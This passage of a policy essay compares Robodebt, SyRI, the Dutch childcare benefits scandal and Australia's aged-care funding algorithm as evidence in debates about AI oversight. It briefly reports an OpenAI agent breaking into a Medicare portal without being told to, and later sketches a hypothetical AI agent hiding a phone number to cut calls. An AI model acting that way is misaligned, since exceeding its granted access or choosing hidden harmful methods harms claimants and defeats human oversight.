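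The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on Robodebt in 2017. Clarke and colleagues quote the Royal Commission's finding that the two departments "engaged in behaviour designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman". In the resulting report, the Ombudsman identified many problems but was sympathetic to the scheme. Human Services used the report to defend itself against a more critical Senate committee, and the government then dismissed the committee's report.

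In the preface to its report, the Robodebt royal commission described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and called the weakness of institutional checks equally disheartening. The preface appears in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

### Sight, authority and will

Oversight can fail because people cannot see an error, because they see it but lack the authority to stop it, or because those with authority do not want to stop it. The chess analogy concerns the first failure. The table lists each episode under the failure that best describes it and gives a judgment on whether a better tool for checking the software would have helped.

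| Who might have stopped the error | What happened | Main failure | Would a better tool have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt staff | They raised concerns and felt silenced | Authority | No |
| Tribunal members | They could cancel only the debt before them | Authority | No |
| Human Services, 2014–15 | It did not receive the legal advice | Sight | No, it needed the document |
| Social Services, 2015 | An official misled it | Sight | Probably not |
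| The Ombudsman, 2017 | Two departments misled the office | Sight | Perhaps, with direct access to records |
| Senior officials who knew of the warnings | They continued the scheme | Will | No |
| People whom SyRI examined | The State kept the model secret | Sight | Only with access to the model |
| The court in The Hague | The State withheld the model | Sight | Only with access to the model |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Human Services could have asked directly whether averaging was lawful, so its ignorance may have come partly from a lack of will. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot order a department to make them, so a better-informed investigation might still have changed nothing.

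In most of the episodes where people could not see the error, someone was hiding information from them. In chess, by contrast, a player can see the program's move and still not know whether it is good. Anyone who understood Robodebt's income averaging could see what was wrong with it. SyRI may have been just as simple, but nobody outside the government could check, and a tool for explaining models would have been useless without access to the model.

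The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits the chess analogy better, because the civil servants who investigated high-scoring applicants could not see why they had scored high. A tool that listed the reasons might have revealed the role of citizenship, but it would not have softened the rules that cost families their whole benefit.

The SyRI case also shows that overseers can reject a system without understanding how it works, because the judges had the authority to rule against SyRI even though its operator would not explain it. Good Ancestors Policy proposed a similar rule in 2023, under which New South Wales would keep out new versions of the most advanced AI models until their developers could show, through research into how the models work, that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely.

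### Who would use the tools?

Good Ancestors wants to give better tools to public servants. In Robodebt, though, some public servants were concealing the problem, and others knew about it but had no power. A tool that detected false debts would have given senior officials much the same information as the tribunal rulings they were already disregarding. Murray and colleagues instead conclude from the scheme that institutions need a strong culture of ethics and systems for holding people accountable.

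The record supports the proposal for an institute more than the proposal for tools, provided the institute is independent of the departments it examines and free to publish its findings. Public evidence can also affect officials' willingness to act. The government continued the scheme for years despite unfavourable tribunal rulings, but conceded once Deanna Amato's case reached the Federal Court, where a judgment would have been public and hard to ignore.

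However, an AI safety institute would not necessarily do this job. Recommendation 17.2 calls for audits of automated systems' technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use. An institute whose staff specialised in advanced models might have little interest in a program as simple as Robodebt's, which averaged annual income over 26 fortnights. Robodebt's most basic defect was that it was unlawful, and the recommendation does not mention checking whether a system is lawful, although a fairness audit would probably have uncovered the false debts.

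Good Ancestors also wants an institute for other reasons, which don't depend on Robodebt. The charity told the Treasury in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) that an institute would reduce the risks of advanced AI and also help the economy, because Australians would adopt AI faster if they thought it was safe.

### The safety side's reply

A safety advocate can accept all of this and reply that Robodebt was the easy case. Every successful challenge relied on someone understanding the error. Claimants could produce payslips that contradicted the averaged figures, lawyers could compare the method with the legislation, and tribunal members could follow both arguments. If it took about four years to stop an error that an ordinary person could understand, an error that no one understood might never be discovered, and the tribunal and the courts would have no evidence of it to assess.

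According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission also warned that future programmes with more sophisticated AI could have even more disastrous effects. AI would act faster and on a larger scale, and people would find it harder to trace failures. This was a forecast, not a finding about Robodebt, whose software the commission described as "extremely rigid".

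The best evidence for the forecast comes from advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that these models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The inability to see errors is therefore a serious problem for the future, regardless of what happened in Robodebt.

Poor visibility also makes the other failures worse. An official who would rather not know about a problem has a better excuse when nobody can explain the system, and a junior employee who suspects an error has less evidence to show a superior. Tools that make errors visible could therefore help even where the main problem is a lack of authority or will. But Robodebt suggests they would help only so much, because its officials already had a written legal opinion, tribunal rulings and staff complaints, all in plain English.

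### An algorithm that staff could not override

When Good Ancestors asked for better tools, the Australian government had already decided to use an algorithm to determine how much funding older Australians receive for care at home. The algorithm's supervisors would have no power to correct its results. It has been in use since 1 November 2025, under a programme called Support at Home.

An assessor interviews the person, which can take up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The questionnaire includes 11 established clinical tests, which the assessor uses as required. An algorithm then sets a funding level based first on what the person can do unaided, then on how well their existing support meets their needs, and finally on any factors that complicate the case. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged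 Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it has more in common with Robodebt than with a modern AI model.

An official called the assessment delegate makes the formal decision, but the law does not allow the delegate to choose a different level. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show how the department explained this to the organisations that employ assessors. Assessors had to accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support, but staff could override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes. The department planned to monitor how often staff used the override and to address any misuse through its management of the organisations' contracts.

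*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the delegates were for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the information in it accurately describes the person. Assessors can also write free-text comments, which help them draw up a support plan, but the algorithm does not use the comments.

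In this case, the supervisors could often see what they believed to be an error, and many wanted to correct it, but they lacked the authority. Even if a perfect oversight tool had shown an assessor that a funding level was too low and why, the assessor would still have had to accept it. The case therefore supports Good Ancestors' claim that a human in the loop is not enough, but for a reason unrelated to the system's capability.

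Greg Pugh, another department official, told the senators that the government removed the override because people with similar needs had been receiving very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors had approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60 per cent.

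This resembles a step in the chess analogy. Managers compare human judgement with a machine's, conclude that human intervention makes the results worse, and stop it. People could lose their authority because others believe the system's judgement is better than theirs. If so, the aged care algorithm illustrates the safety argument better than Robodebt, whose designers never claimed that averaging was better than a caseworker's judgement.

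But the department had shown only that human assessors were inconsistent, not that the algorithm was accurate. An algorithm that gave everyone the lowest level would be perfectly consistent. To reassure assessors, the department told them it had built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, most of which came from a trial in 2023. Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the trial data, had been more cautious. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would operate alongside existing funding assessments, and it said its review did not cover whether the algorithm performed well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

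Critics doubt the measurements too. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when assessors use them together. If each test is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all 11 are right is 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, since few people need all 11 tests and some errors would not change the funding level.

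The review figures do not show how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who are satisfied with a decision rarely ask for a review, and a review can also correct a mistake in the information the assessor entered. At the time of the hearing, the department had completed 181 reviews of assessment decisions and changed 24 of them, or 13 per cent. In a later count by Aged Care Guide, the department had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59 per cent of those it decided. It had closed another 317 requests because people withdrew them or had no legal standing.

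People outside the department also had trouble seeing how the system worked. In an internal email in October 2025, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official also noted that the published rules covered only its first two stages and left out the equations for complicating factors. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that, a year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the department had the equations and the public did not. As with SyRI, outsiders could not check the system because the government had not published enough about it.

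The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the aged care assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, including 17.2. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) had already called for human oversight in April. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee asked in November for immediate legislation to allow overrides.

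The government has given way slowly. By June 2026 it had made it easier to correct mistakes in the information that assessors enter, but assessors still could not change the result (HelloCare, 2026). This could tempt them to exaggerate a person's difficulties to reach the level that seems right, which would make the records less reliable. In July, after the Senate passed an override bill that Labor opposed, the minister promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The independent MP Kate Chaney objects that the government's solution covers only "clearly incorrect" results (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*).

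Whether a broader override would improve decisions depends on how often assessors are right when they disagree with the algorithm. Nobody has published that figure. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, and at the Senate hearing the department could not say how often delegates had challenged the results. An independent review of the algorithm, due in the first half of 2027, could try to estimate the figure by having experts reassess a sample of the disputed cases.

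## What facts does each side leave out when it retells the cases?

Writers who cite Robodebt or SyRI in arguments about AI usually give the case a paragraph or less, so they have to leave things out. Some omissions are harmless, but others remove a fact that would weaken the argument, and people in both camps make some of the same damaging omissions.

### Was Robodebt a failure of technology?

Robodebt's software followed business rules that officials had written, but many people who retell the case call it AI. The socialist magazine Jacobin used Robodebt as the main example in its article *AI Is Being Used to Attack the Working Poor* (2023). In RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* (2023), Dana McKay, who studies how people interact with technology, described the scheme as a "misuse of AI decision-making". On the safety side, Crikey's writer presented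 it as misaligned AI. Turk called Robodebt AI-based and then described the aged-care assessment tool as "another such nasty bureaucratic AI system", though that tool also runs on fixed rules.

Terry Carney, a legal scholar who once sat on the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals, distinguishes automated decision-making from AI in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). He defines automated decision-making as software that effectively replaces an official's judgement, whereas AI produces predictions or decisions "without explicit programming". By these definitions, Robodebt was automated decision-making but not AI.

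Paul Henman, who has studied Centrelink's computer systems for decades, goes further and denies that Robodebt was a failure of technology. His 2025 article is titled *Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: Why Robodebt was not a techno-failure*. Carney says "useful idiots" refers to an "overly responsive" public service culture, one too eager to give ministers what they wanted.

That title is hard to reconcile with Henman's 2017 paper *The computer says ‘DEBT’*, written while the scheme was still running. Henman concluded that the algorithm did not perform as intended. Averaging misapplied the law, and the software sometimes counted the same wages twice when the tax office and Centrelink had different names for the same employer.

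An invented example shows how these two faults differ. The simplified rules are the same as before: a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, a free area of A$100 and a taper of 50 cents in the dollar. A café worker earns a steady A$400 a fortnight and declares all of it, so she is entitled to A$350. If the software counts the café twice because it appears under two names, it records her earnings as A$800 and her entitlement as only A$150. This creates a false debt of A$200 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over a year. Averaging does not contribute to the debt, because her wages do not change. Better software would remove the debt by recognising both names as one business, but it could not make averaging lawful.

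Henman's two positions are therefore compatible if the question is what caused most of the damage, because flawless software would still have raised the averaged debts. But "not a techno-failure" is too generous a description of the whole scheme, as is Anton van den Hengel's remark, quoted by Graycar and Masters, that the "technology did what it was asked very effectively." The Royal Commission found that the system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared and treated some allowances wrongly. Nobody had tested its screens on users before the launch. Clarke and colleagues study Robodebt as a failed information system. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Robo debt and digital government* faults the commission for not really tackling technology, since the data matching was far from rigorous and broke the legal requirements that applied to it.

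Both sides leave out that Robodebt did not learn from data. This limits what critics can use the case to prove, because the AI industry did not cause the harm and there was no training data to audit for bias. Their claim about how institutions treat poor people holds up better, since the government needed only simple division to do the damage. The omission matters more for safety advocates, because a program that never learned anything is not evidence of how learned behaviour goes wrong.

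In *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), published by his research centre, the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, van den Hengel points out that automation magnifies human decisions, which remain human decisions. If so, the officials who wanted the debts would also have decided what to ask of the AI, so his argument doesn't support the title's claim.

### What automation added to averaging

Centrelink's staff averaged incomes before Robodebt. In the overview chapter of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission explains that compliance officers did this in limited circumstances, often after the claimant had agreed that the average matched their real earnings. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and then a manual version of the new scheme. Staff handled the cases, but they raised debts from tax office data if the claimant didn't respond. Services Australia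 lists this "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's successive names (PAYG, or "pay as you go", is Australia's system of withholding tax from wages). A year before the online system took over, staff were therefore already doing by hand what made Robodebt unlawful.

The Crikey writer left out this fact and blamed "non-human administration of human life". The Information Age journalist who covered the extinction statement also left it out, and attributed the harm to the removal of humans from decisions.

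Automation did change the scale. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen because they showed large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. In September 2016 the department went from a trial on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. It had planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years, which would take about 43 weeks at the new rate instead of 43 years at the old one.

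Speed matters because people need time to notice a mistake. If it took six months to recognise a faulty practice and stop it, officers would process 10,000 files in that time at the old rate, whereas 520,000 people would receive a notice at the new rate.

Automation also made averaging the normal outcome. The pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people got in touch after receiving a letter, and the system averaged the income of those who didn't. By 27 January 2017, the system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with. Henman adds that managers told staff not to intervene even when they suspected a debt was wrong. The process also didn't use the evidence of earnings in Centrelink's own files, which an officer reviewing the case by hand could have used.

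The new system still needed staff, because its online part worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

The speed of Robodebt's software explains the first wave of debts better than the later ones, for which the government's refusal to stop mattered more. The Royal Commission judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. At that point, 99,404 people had averaged debts, fewer than a quarter of the 433,000 in the class action or of the 526,000 whom Carney counts. Some of the others had received their debts during the manual stage, but the scheme also continued, with one pause, for almost three more years.

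Anyone who mentions the earlier averaging should also mention how much changed, because the government defended Robodebt by saying it continued existing practice. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach wouldn't change how the department assessed income. When the complaints began, ministers insisted that the system was the same as before. But the department had stopped checking with employers and moved the burden of proof to claimants. Its reviews went back about five years, though its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

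The history of manual averaging weakens critics' claim that automation caused the injustice, because a clerk could have made the same error. Critics can still argue that automation made the error easy to repeat hundreds of thousands of times. Safety advocates could use this point more than they do, because they worry that automated systems will act faster than people can correct them. Robodebt's first months are an example of this, whatever one thinks of proxy gaming.

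### Savings and the "welfare cop"

The Coalition government that took office in September 2013 had ranked budget control and debt reduction second among its priorities. In July 2014 its social services minister proposed a committee to examine ways of recovering money the public owed the state, including data matching and outside debt collectors. His successor, Scott Morrison, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In February, officials sent him the proposal that became Robodebt.

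The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt itself. The same package assigned federal police officers to welfare fraud, though such fraud was tiny according to evidence before the Royal Commission. Moynihan's *Robodebt: When automation fails* describes how the human services minister, Alan Tudge, went on television and told people with debts that they "may end up in prison".

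Moynihan, who studies public administration, writes that the department measured the scheme's success by gross savings, not accuracy, and that the hoped-for savings became targets in practice. He calls this attitude a "clawback logic", in which the state's wish to recover money crowds out its other duties. Some design choices fit that description. Staff took advice on "behavioural insights" and then deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

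Calling Robodebt misaligned AI makes a policy look like an engineering accident. In AI safety, misalignment usually means a gap between what people want from a system and what the system pursues. Ministers wanted large recoveries with few staff, and for a while the software appeared to deliver them. The software conflicted with the law and with claimants' interests, but so did what the ministers wanted.

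Crikey's article includes some of the politics. It ends by calling Robodebt "a decision of the previous government", and it describes a misalignment between the administration of the state and democratic values. This is a fair complaint about a government, but it has little to do with whether software pursues the goals its operators set.

How deliberate the harm was is still debatable. Graycar and Masters quote Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, who considers Robodebt "intentional, and not the result of mistakes in design or implementation". The Royal Commission was slightly more cautious about the scheme's beginning, describing officials as oblivious to the effect on claimants or, worse, callous about it. But ignorance can't explain what happened after January 2017, when newspapers were reporting many demonstrably false debts and the government attacked the people who complained.

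The evidence about individuals is mixed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had misled Social Services but cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. The political pressure for savings is well documented, but there is no proof that the minister corruptly arranged an unlawful scheme. Neither finding fits an account in which a machine went wrong by itself.

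Critics tell the political story more often, but some reduce it to the conduct of one government. Jacobin's writer attributes the design to the Liberal Party (the senior partner in the Coalition) and high-level public servants. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Labor government that called the inquiry also blamed "Liberal Ministers", which it had an obvious interest in doing. *Not my debt* traces Robodebt to about 30 years in which officials, under governments of both parties, extended welfare compliance a little further each year. The Department of Human Services had few other ways to meet annual demands for cuts or to offset the cost of new programmes.

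The Royal Commission observed that hostile rhetoric about welfare had a long history and came from both sides of politics. This history supports the critics' view that institutions were the cause, but it makes the problem harder to solve, because a new government can cancel one algorithm and still ask the department for savings the following year.

### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

Retellings of the Dutch cases often wrongly attribute the childcare scandal's victims to SyRI. Different bodies ran the two systems, and the record of harm is very different. The cases are easy to confuse because both involved Dutch authorities scoring people for possible fraud, and the government resigned over the childcare scandal less than a year after the court struck down the SyRI legislation.

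*Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (Heikkilä, 2022) describes the childcare affair in detail and, correctly, never mentions SyRI. Low income and dual nationality raised a family's risk score. The authorities pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty with huge repayment demands, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. Some victims took their own lives. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data, and later another €3.7 million over its secret blacklists.

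| | SyRI | Childcare benefits scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the system | Social affairs ministry, for groups of public bodies | Tax authority |
| Method | Secret; a simple decision tree, according to the State | A partly self-learning risk model, alongside blacklists |
| What a high score led to | Possible investigation | Suspended payments and an investigation |
| Established wrong | Legislation breached the right to private life | Unlawful, discriminatory data processing and false accusations of fraud |
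| Documented ruin of families | None | Tens of thousands of families |
| What ended it | A court ruling | Exposure by journalists and members of parliament |

In June 2019 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud. Critics can fairly ask what the public gained in return for its loss of privacy. The report undermines the State's claim that it needed so much personal data, but it also makes SyRI a weak example of mass punishment.

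The Hague court found that SyRI breached people's rights, which is serious even if no family was ruined. Its ruling protected everyone whose data the State could link, including people who never knew about the system. Critics who attribute the childcare scandal's victims to SyRI imply that the breach alone wasn't serious enough, and a defender of such systems who spots the mistake can easily use it to dismiss the whole case.

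A court struck down SyRI on human rights grounds, but the self-learning algorithm and the thousands of ruined families come from the childcare scandal. Merging the two affairs makes a better story than either one, but it describes a case that never happened. Someone worried about advanced AI would gain from the merged version too, because the real SyRI, so far as anyone outside the government knows, involved no machine learning.

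Even the childcare scandal had causes other than an algorithm. Heikkilä begins with Chermaine Leysner, a student with three young children, from whom the tax authority demanded more than €100,000. The ordeal lasted nine years and left her depressed and burned out. But she received the letter in 2012, and the authority didn't launch its risk model until 2013, so the model can't have first singled her out. Officials had also been keeping secret lists of suspected fraudsters for two decades. Being on a list raised a person's score in the childcare system, so the software's results partly reflected officials' suspicions.

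### Who ended the schemes

Crikey's writer described Robodebt as a judgement on vulnerable people "without direct recourse or right of reply". Claimants formally had both. The department made them very hard to use, but some claimants used them to end the scheme.

The campaign against Robodebt began within months of the full launch. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister about the errors caused by averaging. Henman records that community legal centres prepared fact sheets, that the campaign group GetUp! built an online tool to help people appeal, and that the website Not My Debt collected their stories. Journalists reported false debts and a young man's suicide. Centrelink staff leaked information and went on strike over their workload.

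Scholars also contributed. In 2018 a tribunal member relied on an article by Carney in ruling that averaging was unlawful. Together, the article and the ruling finally led the Department of Social Services to consult outside solicitors, but it never acted on their draft advice.

Two court cases in 2019 changed the government's position. In the first, brought by a claimant named Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the proceedings. The litigation also forced it to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, whether averaged tax data could prove a debt, a question the government had avoided for years. He advised that September that it could not without further evidence of steady earnings, and the government then conceded the second case, Deanna Amato's.

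In the Netherlands, civil society groups took SyRI to court. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed the tax authority's blacklists, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, helped uncover the scale of the childcare scandal. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his government resigned, but he went on to lead the next government.

These histories support the critics' trust in legal remedies, but mainly when lawyers have allies. Tribunal rulings alone didn't stop Robodebt, and few claimants could have fought a federal court case without help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider the work of legal aid bodies and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding.

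Carney, whose article helped undermine the scheme, is less optimistic about the law than many critics. In a lecture on failures in Australian social services, he argues that reforms have fixed the remedies for individual grievances but done too little about harm to whole groups, or about the pressures that produce it. Omtzigt had a similar worry about Dutch institutions. He told Heikkilä he wasn't sure they were ready for "the next derailment".

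Safety retellings leave out that officials could stop Robodebt by ordinary means. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems, then resumed it after the Ombudsman's report that April. Officials abandoned its central method in November 2019, once the government had lost the legal argument. Although the people harmed had lost control over decisions about their own lives, the operators never lost control of the system, so Robodebt is poor evidence for a danger defined as operators losing control.

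### How closely an illustration has to match

A safety advocate can reply that an illustration need not match in every respect. This is true, but it must match in the respects the argument depends on. Engineers can put a wooden scale model with no engine in a wind tunnel to study how a wing will stall, but not how the engine will fail.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer a way to tell which parts of the comparison hold. They call a system more "agentic" the more it has of four characteristics, especially in combination. Robodebt clearly had one of them:

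- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without detailed instructions on how to do so. Robodebt had almost none, because officials had specified its steps.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which it affects the world without a person stepping in. Robodebt had a great deal, since a debt could follow automatically from an unanswered letter.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective. Robodebt had little. The savings target appeared in budget papers, and the software did not adjust its behaviour to meet it.
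- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which its decisions build on one another over time to reach a goal. Robodebt did none.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their example. A person with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the person no longer decides which papers matter. They contrast such systems with factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but carry out a fixed task. Robodebt was much closer to a factory robot.

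They distinguish their subject from most research on automated decisions in the same way. In an agentic system, people may specify a task but not the method, and the system may act over a long period in surroundings its designers didn't fully anticipate. In 2023 they could explain the lack of research on these systems by noting that few were in public use, which is no longer true. The OpenAI agent got its data by breaking into the Medicare portal, which nobody had told it to do. Robodebt's software could not have departed from its instructions in this way.

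Murray and colleagues argue that algorithms that developers derive from data tend to behave far less predictably than those that people program by hand. A researcher could have worked out from Robodebt's rules exactly what it would do to a casual worker, but reading the instructions given to a system that chooses its own methods isn't enough to predict what it will do.

Robodebt therefore illustrates how directly an automated system can affect people, but it does not illustrate a system choosing its own means. Chan and colleagues describe their work as a continuation of research on automated decisions, and they expect many of the harms to carry over, including diffuse and delayed ones that fall on marginalised people. A safety advocate can justifiably cite Robodebt to show what happens when nobody checks an automated decision, but would be wrong to cite it as evidence that machines will find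 harmful methods of their own.

Even where the technology differs, critics have a strong reply: the same institutions will deploy the more capable AI. Carney identifies efficiency and limits on spending as a key driver of governments' adoption of both automated decisions and AI, and these were also the motives for Robodebt. The Royal Commission accepted that AI could improve public services "when done well", but iTnews reports that it saw meeting this condition as the problem governments had to grapple with. An agency that ignored evidence in its own files could use a better system to pursue the same savings target with the same indifference to claimants.

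The two replies are more worrying when taken together. Robodebt's staff decided to leave the telephone number off the letters, and the Royal Commission could establish this years later. If an agency instead asked an AI agent to redesign the letters so that fewer people call, the agent might remove the number or make it hard to find without any official having chosen that method. The pressure for savings would be the same, but an inquiry would have more trouble finding the decision.

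Chan and colleagues share some critics' concern that describing software as an agent lets the people behind it escape blame. They insist that responsibility stays with humans, much as the law can hold an employer liable for negligently hiring someone who causes harm. They also consider how commercial incentives and company culture shape what individual developers do. But they reject the view that AI agency is only a myth that hides human choices. They write that people who rule out AI agency in advance won't recognise when they are handing their own agency over to machines.

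The critics are right to be suspicious of such language about Robodebt, because officials chose both the goal and the methods. But if a system selected its own methods, an account that mentioned only the officials would leave out part of what happened.

| Fact | Who tends to omit it | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt followed fixed rules | Both sides | Weakens it as evidence about AI, but not as evidence about institutions |
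| Staff averaged incomes by hand first | Both sides | Shifts blame from software to policy; automation still explains the speed and scale |
| Ministers wanted savings and a hard line on welfare | Mainly the safety side | Undermines the description of Robodebt as an accident of misalignment |
| SyRI was separate from the childcare scandal | Writers on either side who merge them | Limits SyRI to a proven breach of rights, without ruined families |
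| Claimants, lawyers, journalists and campaigners ended the schemes | Mainly the safety side | Supports trust in legal remedies and counts against a story of lost control |

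## Do the two readings call for different policies?

A government can act on both readings of Robodebt, as long as the measures they call for don't need the same money or parliamentary time. The obvious place to look for a conflict is Australia, where critics of automated welfare have been waiting since July 2023 for legal reforms that the Royal Commission recommended. Safety advocates, meanwhile, have seen the government set up an AI safety institute and promise a regulator.

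### What each side asks for

The Royal Commission's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 cover much of what the critics want. In 17.1, which Hamilton (2023) reproduces on the federal parliament's website, the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It said people should have a clear way to seek review of an automated decision. It also said departments should state on their websites that they use automation, explain there in plain language how it works, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In 17.2, the commission proposed that either a new body or an existing one with more powers audit these systems.

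Both recommendations say only that the government "should consider" acting, so it could accept them without committing to a law. Critics want more. Alston asks for a proper legal basis for each system. Others want a public register, reasons for each decision and bans on some uses, such as Amnesty's proposed ban on nationality in risk scores.

Safety advocates want an AI safety institute, tools for overseeing AI, and tests of the most capable models. Some also want binding standards for the companies that build those models.

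| Demand | Mainly from | Relation to the other side's demands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for each system | Critics | Compatible, but needs parliamentary time |
| Public register and published rules | Critics | Overlaps, since outside experts could look for either side's concerns |
| Reasons and human review | Critics | Compatible, though safety advocates doubt that review is enough |
| Bans on some uses | Critics | Overlaps with proposals to keep out models that nobody can explain |
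| A body to audit government systems | Both | Coincides, if the body also examines simple software |
| Oversight tools | Safety advocates | Compatible, and useful to auditors of complex systems |
| Tests of the most capable models | Safety advocates | Competes for money and specialist staff |
| Standards for companies that build them | Safety advocates | Competes for parliamentary time |

The overlap will grow if departments replace fixed rules with machine learning. Publishing Robodebt's rules would have exposed its fault, but little can be learned about how a large AI model works by reading the billions of numbers inside it. The experts the Royal Commission wanted to involve would therefore need tools like those Good Ancestors wants the government to buy.

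Some critics also share the charity's doubts about human review. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites a warning by Kak and Green that rules on human oversight have given people shallow protection. Such rules can give a harmful system a rubber stamp and leave frontline staff to take the blame for failures they could not control. Good Ancestors expects reviewers to fail because AI will become too capable for them to oversee, while Kak and Green expect institutions to use reviewers as cover for harmful systems. Better tools for reviewers would address the charity's worry but not Kak and Green's.

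### Three years of "ongoing"

The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that the government set aside A$22 million over four years to implement all 56 of the commission's recommendations. According to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Attorney-General's Department was to receive new funding to develop the legal framework.

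A year later, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 as "ongoing". Other reforms had gone ahead first. In October 2024, a new tribunal opened and the government introduced a bill to strengthen scrutiny of public agencies, according to the department's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. The government had also noted that 17.1 overlapped with its planned changes to privacy law, according to Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after robodebt*.

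The public consultation on automated decisions opened on 13 November 2024, 16 months after the Royal Commission reported. By the time it closed in January 2025, the Attorney-General's Department had spoken with 46 individuals and organisations, including disability, social security and migration groups. The department also received more than 40 submissions and 20 replies to a short survey. In August 2025 it said the feedback would inform its work on the Commission's recommendation 17.1, but gave no date for a law.

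iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department had received money for essentially the same work in 2023.

Australian agencies have disclosed little about what they automate. According to iTnews, a January 2026 study by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and none of the 23 published a policy on using them.

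Andrew Wilkie, an independent, and Penny Allman-Payne, of the Greens, instead introduced a bill that would require a human check on automated welfare processes, require that people be told when a debt notice was automated, and stop the government from pursuing debts after six years. Jackson and Brown report in *Robodebt ghosts loom large as AI use increases* that nobody expected it to pass, since it was not a government bill.

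Kate Chaney's bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, covers the whole federal government. She says in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that it would require openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. OPAX, a site that tracks parliament, has a more detailed machine-written summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). According to the summary, agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision and, with some exceptions, could not automate discretionary judgements. The bill would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit the systems, which would fulfil 17.2 without a new body.

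As of late November 2026, OPAX listed no progress on the bill since Chaney introduced it. Four of her five other bills on the site have dropped off parliament's agenda. Her bill is therefore more likely to put pressure on the government than to become law.

### The disability insurance bill

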